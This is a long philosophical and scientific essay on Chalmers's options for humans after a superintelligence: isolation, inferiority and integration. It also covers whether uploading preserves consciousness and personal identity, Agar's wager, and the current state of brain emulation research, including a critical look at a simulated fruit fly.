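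In the symposium, *She won't be me* by the psychologist Susan Blackmore (2012) undermined Chalmers's ranking in a different way. Blackmore accepts that nobody survives from one moment to the next, and finds the thought liberating. If she is right, it is hard to see how self-interest could favour any of the four options, because nobody alive today will be there to experience them. Chalmers replied that people can have other reasons to care about their future selves, much as they care about others in their community. He added that he found it impossible to give up this concern, whether or not there is a reason for it.

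### Whether isolation is a choice

Chalmers compares isolation to a country cutting itself off from foreign culture and technology. The comparison works only if the isolated people could have learned something from the contact. Someone who ignores a process that no human could understand may lose very little, whereas a country that refuses foreign medicine loses lives.

Hutter thinks the machines' affairs would soon be incomprehensible in this way. He first imagines an inward explosion, in which a fixed amount of matter becomes ever more efficient computers. Outsiders could record what was happening and study it in slow motion, but they would keep falling further behind. Eventually they could measure only general properties, as physicists do with a gas, and the process would look like a black hole seen from a safe distance. He also gives a mathematical reason. The machines would try to compress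 their data to save memory, and perfectly compressed data looks the same as random noise.

People could live with this kind of isolation, though it might be dull. In an outward explosion, however, the machines turn more and more matter into computers and compete with humans for resources. Outsiders could probably only flee, and the expansion would soon be too fast to escape. Whether people can remain isolated therefore depends mostly on how much the machines expand, which Chalmers leaves out when he compares isolation to a country choosing to close its borders.

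In his reply, Chalmers was slightly more optimistic that outsiders would notice an intelligence explosion. He wrote that they might see some external effects of an inward explosion, and that an outward one might involve "a brief period of interaction with outsiders (or alternatively, sudden death)".

### Living as an inferior

Chalmers worries about the difference in speed between humans and machines. For a machine that thinks a thousand times as fast as a person, a ten-minute conversation with a human is like one that takes about a week, and a month-long election campaign is like one that takes 83 years. Such machines could hardly govern themselves if they had to wait for human voters.

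The difference in speed is mainly an obstacle to making decisions together, and much less of an obstacle to living in the same world. Hutter points out that insiders could talk to outsiders in slow motion, and that software minds could run at different speeds. A machine could therefore leave a slow copy of itself in charge of its dealings with humans. This would take few of its resources, but it would happen only if the machine's goals gave it a reason to do so.

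Hanson's commentary in effect proposes a way for humans to live with being less capable than machines. According to Chalmers, Hanson compared the conflict between humans and machines to ordinary conflicts between generations, in which the old want to keep their power. Retired people are often less capable than the workers around them, but many live comfortably on savings and pensions. In *Chalmers Reply #2*, an Overcoming Bias post summarizing his commentary, Hanson recommended strong legal enforcement of retirement and inheritance contracts. He also recommended that humans and machines keep the peace with each other through the same institutions they use among themselves. A machine that cheated a human would then be weakening rules that protected it from other machines.

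Chalmers replied that the comparison fails because machines would be far more powerful than humans. Humans might have too little to offer in return for the machines' loyalty, and the machines might have little reason to respect human law. He mentioned what happened when invading societies met indigenous ones. This is a strong example of how shared institutions fail to protect the weaker side when the stronger side can easily make exceptions. European settlers relied on contracts among themselves while breaking treaties with the people whose land they took.

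In *When Is “Soon”?*, Hanson objected that Chalmers claims to discuss superintelligence in general but relies on a very sudden takeoff when pressed. Speed does matter to their disagreement, because if machines overtook humans over several generations, people would have time to buy shares in the new economy and make the laws that protect them hard to change, whereas in a takeoff of a few months they would have to rely on the laws and savings they already had. But even a slow transition could leave humans far weaker than the machines, so Hanson still needs to explain why the law would continue to protect them.

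The dispute also shows that "inferior" can mean either less able or lower in legal standing. Citizens of a democracy differ greatly in ability, but each has one vote and the same right to a fair trial. Humans could likewise be much less able than the machines and still have equal legal standing, while an upload could be as able as any machine and have no rights. Chalmers's reason for expecting inferiority to fail concerns ability, but much of the word's unpleasantness comes from its suggestion of lower standing.

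Chalmers also expects inferiority to make human lives less significant. Yet many people already live well among others who are better than they are at almost everything. Children do, though they expect to grow up, and adults judge what they do by the standards of their age. A weak chess player can enjoy a lifetime of games against other weak players. A game between friends is still worth playing even though computers have beaten the world's best players since the 1990s.

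The case of an ordinary scientist is less reassuring. A botanist who will never rival Darwin can still describe a moss that nobody else has studied. Her work matters because great botanists don't have time to study every moss. Superintelligent machines that could copy themselves would have the time. She could still enjoy her work, as the chess player does, but it would no longer add anything the world would otherwise lack. Chalmers noted earlier in the paper that some intellectual pursuits might come to seem pointless, and he was probably right about those whose value lies in the result.

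How much this inferiority matters depends on what makes a life significant, which is also the subject of Nick Bostrom's book *Deep Utopia*. A father matters to his daughter even if he is not the best parent, because she wants him rather than a more skilful substitute. Inferiority threatens the significance that comes from doing what others can't, but not most other kinds of significance.

Chalmers admits that inferiority might be more attractive if human happiness were the machines' greatest value, though he would still much prefer humans to be their peers. But machines could care about people above all else and still misunderstand what they need. A story that the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer wrote for a 2026 volume on the ethics of AI illustrates this with humans who are completely devoted to ants. The narrator helps kill an anteater and cares more about killing it than about his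 own safety. When the ants later begin to die in large numbers, the humans don't know what to do, or even whether to respond, so they carry on supporting the ants that are left.

### What integration would require

The claim that humans must eventually give up their biological brains follows fairly directly from the aim of keeping up. A neuron rarely fires more than a few hundred times a second, while the transistors in an ordinary processor can switch billions of times a second. Hutter adds that a brain has limited capacity even when connected directly to a computer. Only the artificial part of an enhanced person could keep growing, so the biological part would eventually become superfluous. For similar reasons, he doubts that drugs and genetic engineering could produce a singularity.

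The mathematical physicist Frank Tipler reached a similar conclusion from cosmology. According to Awret, Tipler believes that the universe will collapse and become too hot for biological life, so living beings must either upload or design AI that can survive. Chalmers expected most physicists to reject some of Tipler's assumptions, including the claim that the universe must end this way. Even if it does, the collapse is too far off to give anyone alive today a reason to upload.

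Hutter's reasoning applies only to people who want to match the machines. Someone content with an IQ of 200 and a lifespan of 150 years could remain biological, though Chalmers would presumably still count this as inferiority.

Giving up biology might not be enough, either. In another commentary, *Satori Before Singularity*, Shanahan (2012) argued that human thought has a built-in flaw, which is that it deeply divides the self from the world. He believed that any artificial mind based on the human design would inherit this flaw, even if its brain were larger or faster. If he is right, an upload that ran a million times as fast as a person would still not match a machine with a better design. To do so, it would have to redesign its own way of thinking, and it is unclear whether the original person would survive such a large change.

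Chalmers's comparison is also incomplete, because he gives a drawback for each of the other three options but none for integration. Yet earlier in the paper he mentions that an ongoing intelligence explosion could mean constant competition and instability, which integrated humans would experience directly.

Hutter's commentary suggests a further drawback. He expects people to value a life less once they can easily replace it by copying software. He writes that his own government will stop paying his salary when a digital version of him can do the same research almost for free. If minds are abundant and have backups, people may come to accept freezing, duplicating, modifying or even deleting them. He also expects software minds to compete for computing resources, a struggle that the winners will enjoy and the losers will hate.

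Such a world would undercut the main reason Chalmers gives for preferring integration to inferiority. The botanist who uploads and becomes superintelligent could study a moss as well as any machine, but so could a billion other minds, including copies of herself. She would better understand what the machines were doing, and perhaps have more influence over it, but her work would be no more necessary than before.

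## Whether a person survives being uploaded or greatly enhanced

The botanist who uploads gains nothing herself if the mind in the computer is not conscious, or is conscious but not hers. Chalmers's case for integration therefore works only if a person can survive both uploading and the enhancement that follows.

### Ways of uploading a person

*Mind Uploading* (Chalmers, 2014) describes several uploading procedures, none of which yet works on humans. Many people expect destructive scanning to come first. Technicians would freeze the brain, slice it layer by layer, and record the positions and connections of the neurons in each layer. They would then load the record into a computer model that simulates how neurons behave.

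Gradual replacement produces the same kind of emulation while the brain keeps working. A tiny robot attaches to a neuron and learns to imitate it. Once the imitation is good enough, the robot takes over the neuron's function, perhaps by exchanging radio signals with an outside computer. The process repeats until no living neurons remain, which could take hours or years.

*After Life* (Moravec, 1989) gives the classic picture of gradual replacement. A patient lies awake while a robot surgeon rests a hand on her exposed brain. Microscopic instruments in the hand scan the top few millimetres, and the surgeon writes a program that models this layer. Patient and surgeon adjust the program until its signals nearly match those of the real tissue. The patient can then press a button that lets the program override the tissue for a moment, and she should feel no difference. Once she is satisfied, the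 surgeon makes the connection permanent, removes the redundant cells and starts on the next layer. Eventually her skull is empty. When the surgeon lifts the hand away, her old body goes into spasms and dies. After a moment of darkness, she opens the eyes of a new, artificial body.

Pressing the button can't show whether the program preserves the patient's experience. The program sends the rest of her brain the same signals as the tissue did, so she would report no difference even if that layer had contributed to her experience and the program did not.

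A non-destructive scan would record the brain in equal detail and leave it alive, but Chalmers foresaw no technology that could do this. In reconstruction, a superintelligence would work without the brain, using medical data, videos, writings and other people's memories to build a mind as close as possible to that of someone who may have died long before. A frozen brain is an intermediate case, because future engineers might revive it or scan it.

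### Whether the upload would be conscious

A being is conscious if there is something it is like to be that being, as there is something it is like to taste coffee. Functionalists believe that consciousness depends on how a system's parts affect one another, regardless of what they are made of. Biological theorists believe that only living things can be conscious. Chalmers is closer to the functionalists and bases his argument on gradual replacement of the brain's parts.

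1. Engineers could in principle build an artificial part that responds to every input exactly as a given part of the brain does.
2. If such parts replace the brain one at a time, the person's behaviour never changes, and neither does what she says about her experience.
3. Her consciousness must either vanish suddenly, fade gradually or stay as it was.
4. If it vanished suddenly, replacing one tiny component, such as a single neuron, would have to end a full conscious life. This is extremely unlikely.
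5. If it faded, she would at some stage be conscious but badly wrong about her own experience. She might see only in black and white, for example, while believing that she still saw colours. This is implausible too.
6. So her consciousness most probably stays as it was, and a fully replaced brain is conscious.

Biological theorists can reject the fifth step because they should expect such a mistake. In *Ray Kurzweil and Uploading* (2011), the philosopher Nicholas Agar compares the patient to someone with Alzheimer's disease whose electronic assistant supplies the names she has forgotten, except that the patient would not know about the assistant. The patient would still perform every task, so nothing would alert her that her mind was shrinking. People with Anton's syndrome, a rare condition, make a mistake of this kind. Brain damage has left them blind, yet they insist that they can see.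 But they also walk into furniture, whereas Chalmers's patient would behave normally, so the syndrome makes his fifth step less certain without refuting it.

Asking the uploads would not help either. The philosopher John Searle imagined sitting in a room and using an English rule book to choose which Chinese characters to pass out in reply to those passed in. People outside would think that someone in the room understood Chinese, although he understood none. Searle concluded that a computer, which also follows rules for handling symbols, can behave intelligently without understanding anything. If he is right, an upload would insist that it was conscious whether or not it was. Chalmers predicts that most people will stop doubting that uploads are conscious once they have friends and relatives with partly artificial brains. He is probably right, but those friends and relatives would behave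 normally whether or not they were conscious.

The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory gives a different reason for doubt. It holds that consciousness depends on how strongly a system's physical parts act on one another as a whole, not on the computation they perform. An ordinary digital computer would therefore have almost no consciousness even if it simulated a brain perfectly, though a machine with physical circuits that affected one another as neurons do might have a great deal. Chalmers allows the replacement parts to be either silicon circuits inside the skull or processes in a distant computer, but if this theory is right, whether the person remained conscious could depend on which was used. The theory is controversial, and its supporters must accept that a person's experience could fade without her noticing.

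Another objection is to the first step. Pigliucci (2014), in *Mind uploading*, points out that a computer model of rain is not wet, so a model of a brain may also lack something that matters. He adds that neurons grow, form connections and respond to chemical signals, and that artificial ones might not be able to do all this. Chalmers agrees about the rain but replies that a simulated computer is a computer, because being a computer depends on organisation. He needs the replacement argument to show that consciousness is like computing in this way, rather than like wetness.

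A commentary from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) partly agrees with Pigliucci. Engineers can build an artificial heart because they can observe everything a heart does from outside, but they cannot observe everything about consciousness that way. This is a good reason to doubt that anyone could tell whether an upload had worked, but not a reason to think uploading is impossible, since engineers might copy everything that mattered without knowing which parts those were.

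### Whether it would be the same person

Even a conscious upload might be a different person from the original. If the botanist had a perfect twin with all her memories, the twin would be conscious, but the botanist would still have every reason to fear her own death.

Chalmers turns this worry into an argument about a man called Dave. Suppose a scanner makes a conscious upload of Dave and leaves his brain unharmed. The original keeps Dave's house, job and friends, and most people would regard the upload as a copy. If the upload isn't Dave while the original is alive, it is hard to see how killing the original could turn it into him. Pigliucci uses the same reasoning to conclude that destructive uploading is suicide. Carboncopies, an organisation that promotes research on brain emulation, points out that the upload would be as convinced that the procedure had worked as the original was that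 it had failed, and that people usually take the original's word for it.

The main theories of personal identity give different verdicts.

| View | What survival requires | Destructive scan | Scan that spares the original | Gradual replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological | The same living body, or the same living brain | The person dies | The person survives only as the original | The person dies if the brain is essential, but may survive if a living body is enough |
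| Psychological | Memories and other mental states that continue through the right causes | The person survives | The original and the upload have similar claims | The person survives |
| Closest continuer | A later being that continues the person more closely than any rival | The person survives as the upload | The person survives as the original | The person survives |
| Parfit's | Identity is not what matters; psychological links are | What matters continues | What matters continues twice | What matters continues |

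The closest-continuer view avoids the argument about Dave, but it makes the upload's identity depend on what happens to the original brain. If a technician forgot to destroy that brain, the upload would not be Dave, although the upload itself would be no different.

Philosophers are divided on whether a person would survive being uploaded. Chalmers cites a 2009 survey of 931 philosophers that included a question about teleportation, in which a machine destroys the body and builds an exact duplicate from new matter. Of the respondents, 38% leaned towards the view that the person would survive, and 31% thought the person would die. Among those who held a psychological view of identity, 67% chose survival, compared with 12% of those who held a biological view. In the 2020 edition of the survey, which included a question about uploading itself, about twice as many chose death as survival.

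Gradual replacement makes a better case for survival. Suppose surgeons replace 1% of Dave's brain each month. He is surely still Dave after the first month. If he is the same person each month as he was the month before, then he is still Dave after 100 months, when he has no living neurons left. A critic could say that one particular replacement kills him, but if surgeons replaced one neuron at a time, the critic would have to claim that replacing a single neuron can kill a person. Or the critic could say that Dave dies gradually, but then the ordinary replacement of matter in the brain may be slowly killing everyone.

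Chalmers then imagines the surgeons working faster. If Dave survives a replacement that takes years, he should survive one that takes hours or seconds, and it is hard to see why he would not survive an instant one. But an instant replacement is very like a destructive scan, which Dave does not survive if the first argument is sound. The two arguments therefore can't both be sound. Chalmers leans towards survival. He would still hesitate before a destructive scan, but he would happily choose gradual replacement over life in an ever slower biological body.

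Weber defends this preference in *Selective Optimism about Mind-Uploading*, arguing that the speed of replacement matters. A ship can survive having its planks replaced over many years, but if a yard scraps it and builds another to the same plan, the result is a new ship. On Weber's account, an object persists when its earlier states cause its later ones, and new parts help it persist only after they have become part of the working whole, which takes time. In his example, an object has 100 parts, and each new part takes three units of time to become established. If one part is replaced per unit, 97 parts are established after ten units. That number falls to 85 at five parts per unit, 70 at ten, and zero if all the parts are replaced at once.

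Weber's account explains why someone might reasonably accept gradual replacement and refuse a scan. But he stipulates the three units, and an artificial neuron that worked perfectly from the first second might need no time to become established. He also has to accept either a sharp boundary between survival and death or a range of speeds at which it is indeterminate whether the person survives. He replies that everyone already has this problem with ships and trees.

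The philosophers Joseph Corabi and Susan Schneider doubt that a person could survive either procedure. They argue that a destructive scan could make someone vanish from Australia and appear in the United States without passing through the places in between, which is not how objects behave. Chalmers answers that some objects do behave this way, and imagines Yale University moving to New Haven by decree. But a university's location is partly a matter of convention, and Chalmers thinks personal survival goes deeper than that. He answers their objection to gradual replacement better. Corabi and Schneider assume a dramatic moment when the computer assembles the data and the upload comes into being. In the procedure Chalmers describes, a working mind is present throughout and moves one neuron at a time.

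The philosopher Michael Hauskeller objects to gradual replacement with an analogy, which Conscious Entities' *Downloading Hauskeller* (2013) recounts. If someone alters a portrait slowly enough, nobody will notice the change, but it will end up as a portrait of a different man. The analogy shows that small steps can add up to a large difference. But the finished portrait no longer looks like the first man, while Dave, after 100 months of gradual replacement, would think and act just as he would have done anyway. The analogy is a better objection to gradual enhancement, which does change how a person thinks.

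Derek Parfit, whose work shaped this debate, questioned whether identity is what matters in survival. Suppose surgeons put the two halves of a woman's brain into two bodies, and both work well. She cannot be identical to both of the resulting people, because they are different people. But it would be strange for her to consider the operation as bad as death, since either half alone would have been enough for her to survive. Parfit concluded that what matters is her psychological relation to both. A scan that spares the original could then be another case of a person dividing in two, which Chalmers considers the best reply to the argument about Dave. This would be little comfort to the man who wakes up in the clinic with the same ageing body, but the person who went in had reason to care about both futures.

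Reconstruction from records is the riskiest method by most of these standards. Chalmers says an optimist would see a reconstructed Einstein as a man waking from a long coma, while a pessimist would see a copy. Anyone who trusts only gradual replacement must side with the pessimist, because no continuous process connects Einstein's brain to the computer. People considering having their brains frozen already have to take a view, since they can leave instructions to be revived rather than scanned.

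### Agar's wager

In *Humanity's End*, Agar argued that people can reject uploading without settling any of this. He modelled his wager on Pascal's argument that it is prudent to believe in God even if he probably doesn't exist. The bet is on who is right: Ray Kurzweil, who thinks computers will be conscious, or Searle, who thinks they can't be. Agar supposes that someone is 80% confident that Kurzweil is right. The values in this table are only illustrative, because Agar doesn't assign any to the outcomes. Death counts as 0, and a long, healthy life with a moderately enhanced biological brain counts as 100.

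| Choice | Machine consciousness is real (80%) | Machine consciousness is not real (20%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upload and destroy the brain | A greatly enhanced life: 110 | Death: 0 | 0.8 × 110 = 88 |
| Decline | A moderately enhanced life: 100 | A moderately enhanced life: 100 | 100 |

With these values, declining is the better choice. If a greatly enhanced life were worth 200, uploading would score 160 and be the better choice, so the wager depends on how much better the uploaded life would be. Agar thinks it would seem only a little better to the person choosing. Most people would prefer a one-in-ten chance of $1 million to a one-in-a-thousand chance of $100 million, because the first million satisfies most of their wishes. Similarly, moderate enhancement would already give people long lives free of disease, and few people have wishes that only a vastly greater intellect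 could satisfy.

Agar originally wrote that the wager required only some chance that Searle was right. Levy (2011), in *Searle's Wager*, objected that too many actions might cause death for anyone to avoid them all. Agar then conceded that the size of the risk matters, according to Philosophical Disquisitions' *Is mind-uploading existentially risky?* (2014). But he argued that the risk is still serious, because well-informed people disagree about machine consciousness and nobody can be sure they are right. He asked readers to imagine a bet that pays a little money if their philosophical beliefs are true and kills them if they are false. Nobody should take that bet, but it is easy to refuse because the prize is small, while supporters of uploading expect a very large one.

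The table also omits the possibility that the upload is conscious but is someone else, which would be just as bad for the person who died as an upload that isn't conscious. Agar says that a person either survives uploading or doesn't, but his two columns cover only an upload that is conscious and the same person, and one that is not conscious. If there is an 80% chance that the upload is conscious and a 70% chance that a conscious upload would be the same person, the chance of survival is only 56%. Uploading would then be the better choice only if the uploaded life were worth more than about 179. Survival could also turn out badly. In a LessWrong discussion of Agar's paper, *Ray Kurzweil and Uploading*, the essayist Gwern warned that a sadist could copy an upload millions of times and torture the copies.

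These points favour declining only if declining leads to a good life. The next table keeps the value of an uploaded life at 110 and changes the alternative.

| What happens to those who decline | Value of declining | Chance of survival above which uploading is better |
|---|---|---|
| Long, healthy life | 100 | 91% |
| Subjugation by more capable beings | 20 | 18% |
| Death from illness within months | 2 | 2% |

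Agar accepts that uploading could be rational for someone with a terminal illness. He expects such cases to be rare, because he thinks medicine will learn to extend life almost indefinitely before anyone can upload. Philosophical Disquisitions replies that this forecast doesn't matter to a dying person deciding whether to upload, because they will know which treatments exist by then.

Elsewhere in *Humanity's End*, Agar argues against extremely long lives because the fear of death would come to dominate them. If so, declining is worth less than the wager suggests. Bhattacharya and Simpson (2014) dispute this prediction in *Life in Over-abundance*, saying it relies on dubious assumptions about how people respond to risk. The wager is stronger if these critics of Agar are right.

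Subjugation is a more serious problem for the wager. Agar expects some people to upload even though he considers it irrational, and he sees little chance of a stable peace between uploads with rapidly growing powers and humans without them. People who follow his advice might therefore end up in the second row of the table. They would then have a reason to upload, unless weak or late uploads would be subjugated too. Agar could fairly answer that this is why nobody should develop the technology, and he does urge caution in AI research. But that is advice for a civilisation, and it doesn't help a person decide what to do once her neighbours have uploaded.

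Someone could try to avoid the risk by making an upload and keeping the original person alive, but that person would gain none of the enhancements and would have helped create one of the beings Agar fears.

### How much a person can grow

Uploading is meant to leave a person's mind as it was, while enhancement is meant to change it. Chalmers thinks that people could survive even a complete redesign of their thinking if it happened one component at a time, with reasonable psychological continuity at each stage. He can't defend this by claiming that nothing changes, as he could for gradual uploading, where each part of the brain is replaced by one that works the same way.

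Vinge thought that anyone who wanted to live indefinitely would have to accept such changes, because a mind that never grew would come to resemble a repeating tape loop after a few thousand years. But if a mind grew enormously and then looked back, he asked, "what fellow-feeling can it have with the soul that it was originally?" In the interview *Singular Visionary* (Kelly, 2010), he compared a person's essence to a thimbleful of indigo dye, which colours the water in a bathtub and leaves a trace of blue in a swimming pool but disappears in the Atlantic. Vinge said that a being a billion times greater than a person would resemble that person about as much as an adult resembles a fertilised egg, which to him was beginning to sound like death. Kelly said that it sounded like birth, and asked whether the egg dies to become a person.

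Kelly's question is a good one, but a fertilised egg, unlike an adult, has no plans or friendships to lose. Suppose that a growing mind keeps 90% of its remaining ties to its original memories, affections and aims each century. After ten centuries it has 35% of them, and after fifty about 0.5%. Almost nothing the original person cared about is left, although no single century looks like a death. She is still alive if survival requires only continuity from each stage to the next, but if it requires keeping a good part of what made her who she was, she has died at some point nobody could identify.

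In Moravec's scenario, an upload running a thousand times faster than a brain would soon want to suppress its boredom and expand its memory. Later it might exchange memories and skills with other minds, until most of what it remembered had happened to someone else. Moravec was enthusiastic about this future, though he thought life, death and identity would lose their present meaning.

Agar opposes radical enhancement, which raises abilities far beyond the human range, but accepts moderate enhancement. He argues that human values are suited to human lives, and that a radically enhanced person might stop caring about what matters most to her now, even if she survives the change. Most parents would be horrified to learn that they would soon be unable to protect their children, and Agar suspects that they would be equally horrified to learn that they would soon stop caring about them. His objection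 applies to enhancement by genes or drugs as well as by electronics, if it changes a person enough.

Levy replied that people can sensibly prepare for interests they don't yet have. A man in his fifties with no interest in bridge might learn it because he expects to enjoy it when he retires. Agar answered that the retired man will still be living a recognisably human life, with friends to play against. A parent could also ask for an enhancement that left her love for her children unchanged. She would need reliable control over how her values developed as her intelligence grew, but with it, Agar's objection would lose much of its force.

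Integration would change people much more than moderate enhancement would. Chalmers defines a superintelligence as at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse, so a person who became the machines' equal would have to change about as much as a mouse that became a human genius. The mouse might survive every step, but it is hard to say what the genius would have in common with it, or why the mouse should have wanted to become one.

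## How far brain emulation has come and whether it could arrive in time

Nobody has completely emulated any animal, not even a worm with 300 neurons. The most advanced attempt so far is a partial model of a fruit fly's brain that steers a simulated body. In one optimistic forecast, the first emulation of a human brain would come in the late 2040s and would not reproduce any particular person. Superintelligent machines might cut the wait to about a year, but people would then depend on the machines they hoped to match by uploading.

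### What an emulation needs

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) distinguishes emulation from simulation, using definitions from a 2008 roadmap by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom. A simulation produces the same outputs as the original by any method, while an emulation does so by reproducing the internal processes that caused them. An AI model trained on a woman's diary might write just as she does, but if asked about a childhood holiday that the diary never mentions, it would probably make up an answer. An emulation of her brain would recall the holiday if she could, and otherwise would report having no memory of it.

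To emulate a brain, researchers need a map of its wiring, recordings of its activity, and rules for how neurons act and change. The map, called a connectome, shows which neurons signal to which others, at junctions called synapses. It shows much less about how strongly they affect each other, because electron microscopes can't identify most of the molecules involved. Recordings from a living brain help fill that gap and let researchers check the finished model. The rules are equations for how a neuron responds within milliseconds and how its connections strengthen or weaken as the animal learns.

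The worm *C. elegans* shows why a wiring map isn't enough to emulate a brain. Scientists published the worm's connectome in 1986 and still can't emulate its nervous system. One team activated neurons in the worm's head and measured the effects on others, covering 23,433 pairs. The signals often travelled differently from what the map predicted. Neurons also release chemicals that act outside the synapses, which the map doesn't show.

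Zanichelli and colleagues found that wiring maps have advanced much further than recordings.

| Animal | Neurons | Wiring map | Best recording of activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm | 300 | About ten complete maps | About half the neurons, for minutes |
| Zebrafish larva | 100,000 | Whole brain imaged, tracing still being checked | About 80% of the brain, roughly once a second |
| Fruit fly | 140,000 | Complete | Most of the brain, but without separating individual neurons |
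| Mouse | 70 million | One cubic millimetre, about 0.2% of the brain | About 1 million neurons, just over 1% |
| Human | 86 billion | One cubic millimetre, 0.00007% of the brain | Tiny samples from patients |

The gap between mapping a brain's structure and recording its activity will probably persist in large brains. A laboratory can spend years imaging dead tissue, but living brain tissue scatters so much light that microscopes can't pick out single cells deeper than about 1.5 millimetres. Anyone emulating a mouse or human brain will therefore have to infer what most neurons do from their structure, which nobody can yet do reliably.

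Computing power is a smaller obstacle. *Building Brains on a Computer* (Schons, 2026) describes a 2024 project at Fudan University in China that simulated 86 billion neurons on 14,000 graphics chips, at 1/120th of normal speed. But the team had to guess the wiring from an MRI scan of one team member's brain, and gave each neuron only a fifth to a tenth of the usual number of synapses. The project showed that computers can run a network with as many neurons as a human brain, but it did not reproduce anyone's brain.

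Zanichelli and colleagues conclude that the field mainly lacks experimental data, and estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on emulation. A field that small could grow quickly with more money. *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (2025), a short summary of the report, suggests that emulations of animals with under a million neurons could arrive within the decade, at a cost in the low hundreds of millions of dollars.

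Mapping larger brains will be affordable only if the cost per neuron falls much further. It has already fallen from about $16,500 for the first worm to about $100 for recent work on small animals, but at $100 per neuron a human map would cost $8.6 trillion. Schons calculates that for a complete map to cost about $1 billion, the price must fall to $10 per neuron for a mouse and to one cent for a human. A budget of $100 billion for the human map would allow a little over $1 per neuron.

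The cost target for a mouse brain may be close. Checking a computer's tracing of a single rodent neuron costs about $1,000 because the neuron has so many branches. Google's tracing software, PATHFINDER, reduces the manual work about 80-fold, which would cut the cost to roughly $12 per neuron if it fell in proportion. The target for a human brain is a thousand times lower, so reaching it will take more than one such improvement.

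### The fruit fly

In March 2026, Michael Andregg of the San Francisco company Eon Systems announced that the company had uploaded a fruit fly. The brain model came from *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (Shiu and colleagues, 2024) and includes more than 125,000 neurons and 50 million connections from a female fly's connectome. Each model neuron adds up the signals it receives while its charge slowly leaks away, and it fires when the charge reaches a threshold. The number of synapses in the connectome determines each connection's relative strength. Shiu and colleagues tuned only one number, a scaling factor for all the connections, so that stimulating the sugar sensors made a feeding neuron fire at about 80% of its maximum rate.

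Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) explains how the company gave this brain a body. Every 15 milliseconds, the software converts events in a virtual world into signals in the fly's sensory neurons, updates the brain, and moves the body based on the activity of a few output neurons. In the demonstration, the fly follows taste cues towards food, stops to groom when virtual dust lands on its antennae, and then eats.

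The brain model controls less of the simulated fly's movement than the video suggests. A real fly has more than 1,000 neurons that carry commands from the brain to the body. Eon used only a few of them and manually set how strongly each would affect movement. Separate software, trained to imitate real flies, turned commands such as "go forward" into leg movements. Eon compares this to predicting what a car will do from its steering wheel, accelerator and brake. The comparison is fair, but because the separate software produces the leg movements, the lifelike walk is not evidence that the brain model is accurate. Eon also included a model of the visual system, but describes its activity as somewhat "decorative" because it barely influences what the simulated fly does.

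The announcement *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly* (Andregg, 2026) reports "91% behavior accuracy" for the virtual fly but doesn't explain how Eon scored it. The number matches a result for the 2024 model, which had no body. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, that model made 164 experimental predictions, such as which neurons respond to sugar and which ones a fly needs for feeding, and about 91% were correct. (Philip Shiu, who co-wrote their report, led the work on the model and owns shares in Eon, as they disclose.) If Eon's figure comes from that result, it measures how well the model predicts feeding and grooming circuits, which scientists already understood fairly well. It doesn't measure how often the virtual fly, which can't fly, court or fight, behaves like a real one.

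The model can't learn either, because its synapses never change. When a real fly repeatedly smells an odour just before an electric shock, some of the synapses that respond to the odour change in strength, and the fly begins to avoid it. In the model, the strength of each connection depends only on the map and the scaling factor. Once the activity from a shock has died away, the model is as it was before, so it would respond to the odour after the hundredth shock just as it did before the first. A person emulated this way might manage a few minutes of conversation but would form no lasting memory of it.

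Andregg calls the fly "a real uploaded animal", but it lacks several things that Schons thinks any emulation must have, including synapses that change and the effects of hormones. Eon itself warns against treating the demonstration as proof that wiring alone can reproduce everything a fly does. The 2024 model does show that wiring and a very simple neuron model are enough to predict a surprising amount about a few circuits.

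Newer maps could replace some of Eon's hand-made links. *A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) describes a complete map of a male fly's central nervous system, released in September, with over 166,000 neurons and 125 million connections. It includes the nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord, so researchers can follow signals from the senses to the neurons that move the body. The map took a decade to make, and it is not a simulation. Another map, published in June, suggests that Eon's short list of commands leaves out a lot. According to The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new 'embodied' connectome reveals*, local circuits throughout the nervous system share control of the fly's behaviour.

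Januszewski and Jain also report what may be the most useful advance for emulation, a preliminary dataset that combines the wiring and activity of a single larval zebrafish. Researchers can use it to test whether they can predict what neurons do from how they look, which they will have to do for every human brain they emulate.

### How long a human scan would take

Schons expects a good emulation of a small animal within three to eight years. If that succeeds, he estimates that a mouse could follow in the 2030s for about $1 billion, and a human by the late 2040s for tens of billions. He calls these figures optimistic and says the human emulation could take 20 to 50 years longer, possibly until the 2090s. *Will whole brain emulation arrive before other forms of AGI?* gives Sandberg's median estimate as 2064.

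Even the earliest of these dates is about twenty years after the AI that some forecasters expect before 2028. The first human emulation would also be of little use to someone who wants to survive as an upload. Schons expects researchers to build it by combining data from many brains, so it would have a typical human brain's structure but nobody's memories.

Schons doubts that AI will speed up the work dramatically, because so much of it involves handling tissue. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, a 2026 memo on LessWrong, tries to estimate how fast the work could go with superintelligent help. A user named djbinder wrote the memo with the AI model Claude, which produced most of the appendices and their rough calculations.

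The memo bases its scanning estimate on a method that swells brain tissue about 16-fold in a gel, so that ordinary microscopes can make out synapses. One microscope took 6.5 hours to image a thousandth of a cubic millimetre. At that rate, it would need 900,000 years to scan a human brain, which has a volume of about 1.2 million cubic millimetres. Another type of microscope collects data 56 times as fast, which would reduce the time to about 16,000 years. Finishing in one year would take 16,000 of these microscopes, which would cost around $4 billion.

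But the faster microscope's images are still far too coarse to trace every neuron. The memo assumes engineers will combine that microscope's speed with the detail of the slower method. The next table varies only that assumption, with each microscope costing $250,000.

| Speed-up over the slower method | Microscopes for a one-year scan | Cost of microscopes | Time with 16,000 microscopes |
|---|---|---|---|
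| None | 900,000 | $225 billion | 56 years |
| 10 times | 90,000 | $22.5 billion | 5.6 years |
| 56 times, as the memo assumes | 16,000 | $4 billion | 1 year |

Identifying the molecules at each synapse may require several rounds of staining and imaging, and each round adds about as much time or equipment as the first.

Other steps besides scanning would also be slow. Scientists would first have to learn the rules by which synapses change, perhaps by growing neurons in dishes, stimulating them and examining the results. The neurons take one to three months to mature, however intelligent the experimenter is. A million measurements might cost $100 million, and 100 million might cost $5–10 billion, but it's unclear how many would be needed. The scientists would then have to test the whole process on at least one mouse, because scanning a human brain destroys it and they couldn't go back for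 anything they had missed.

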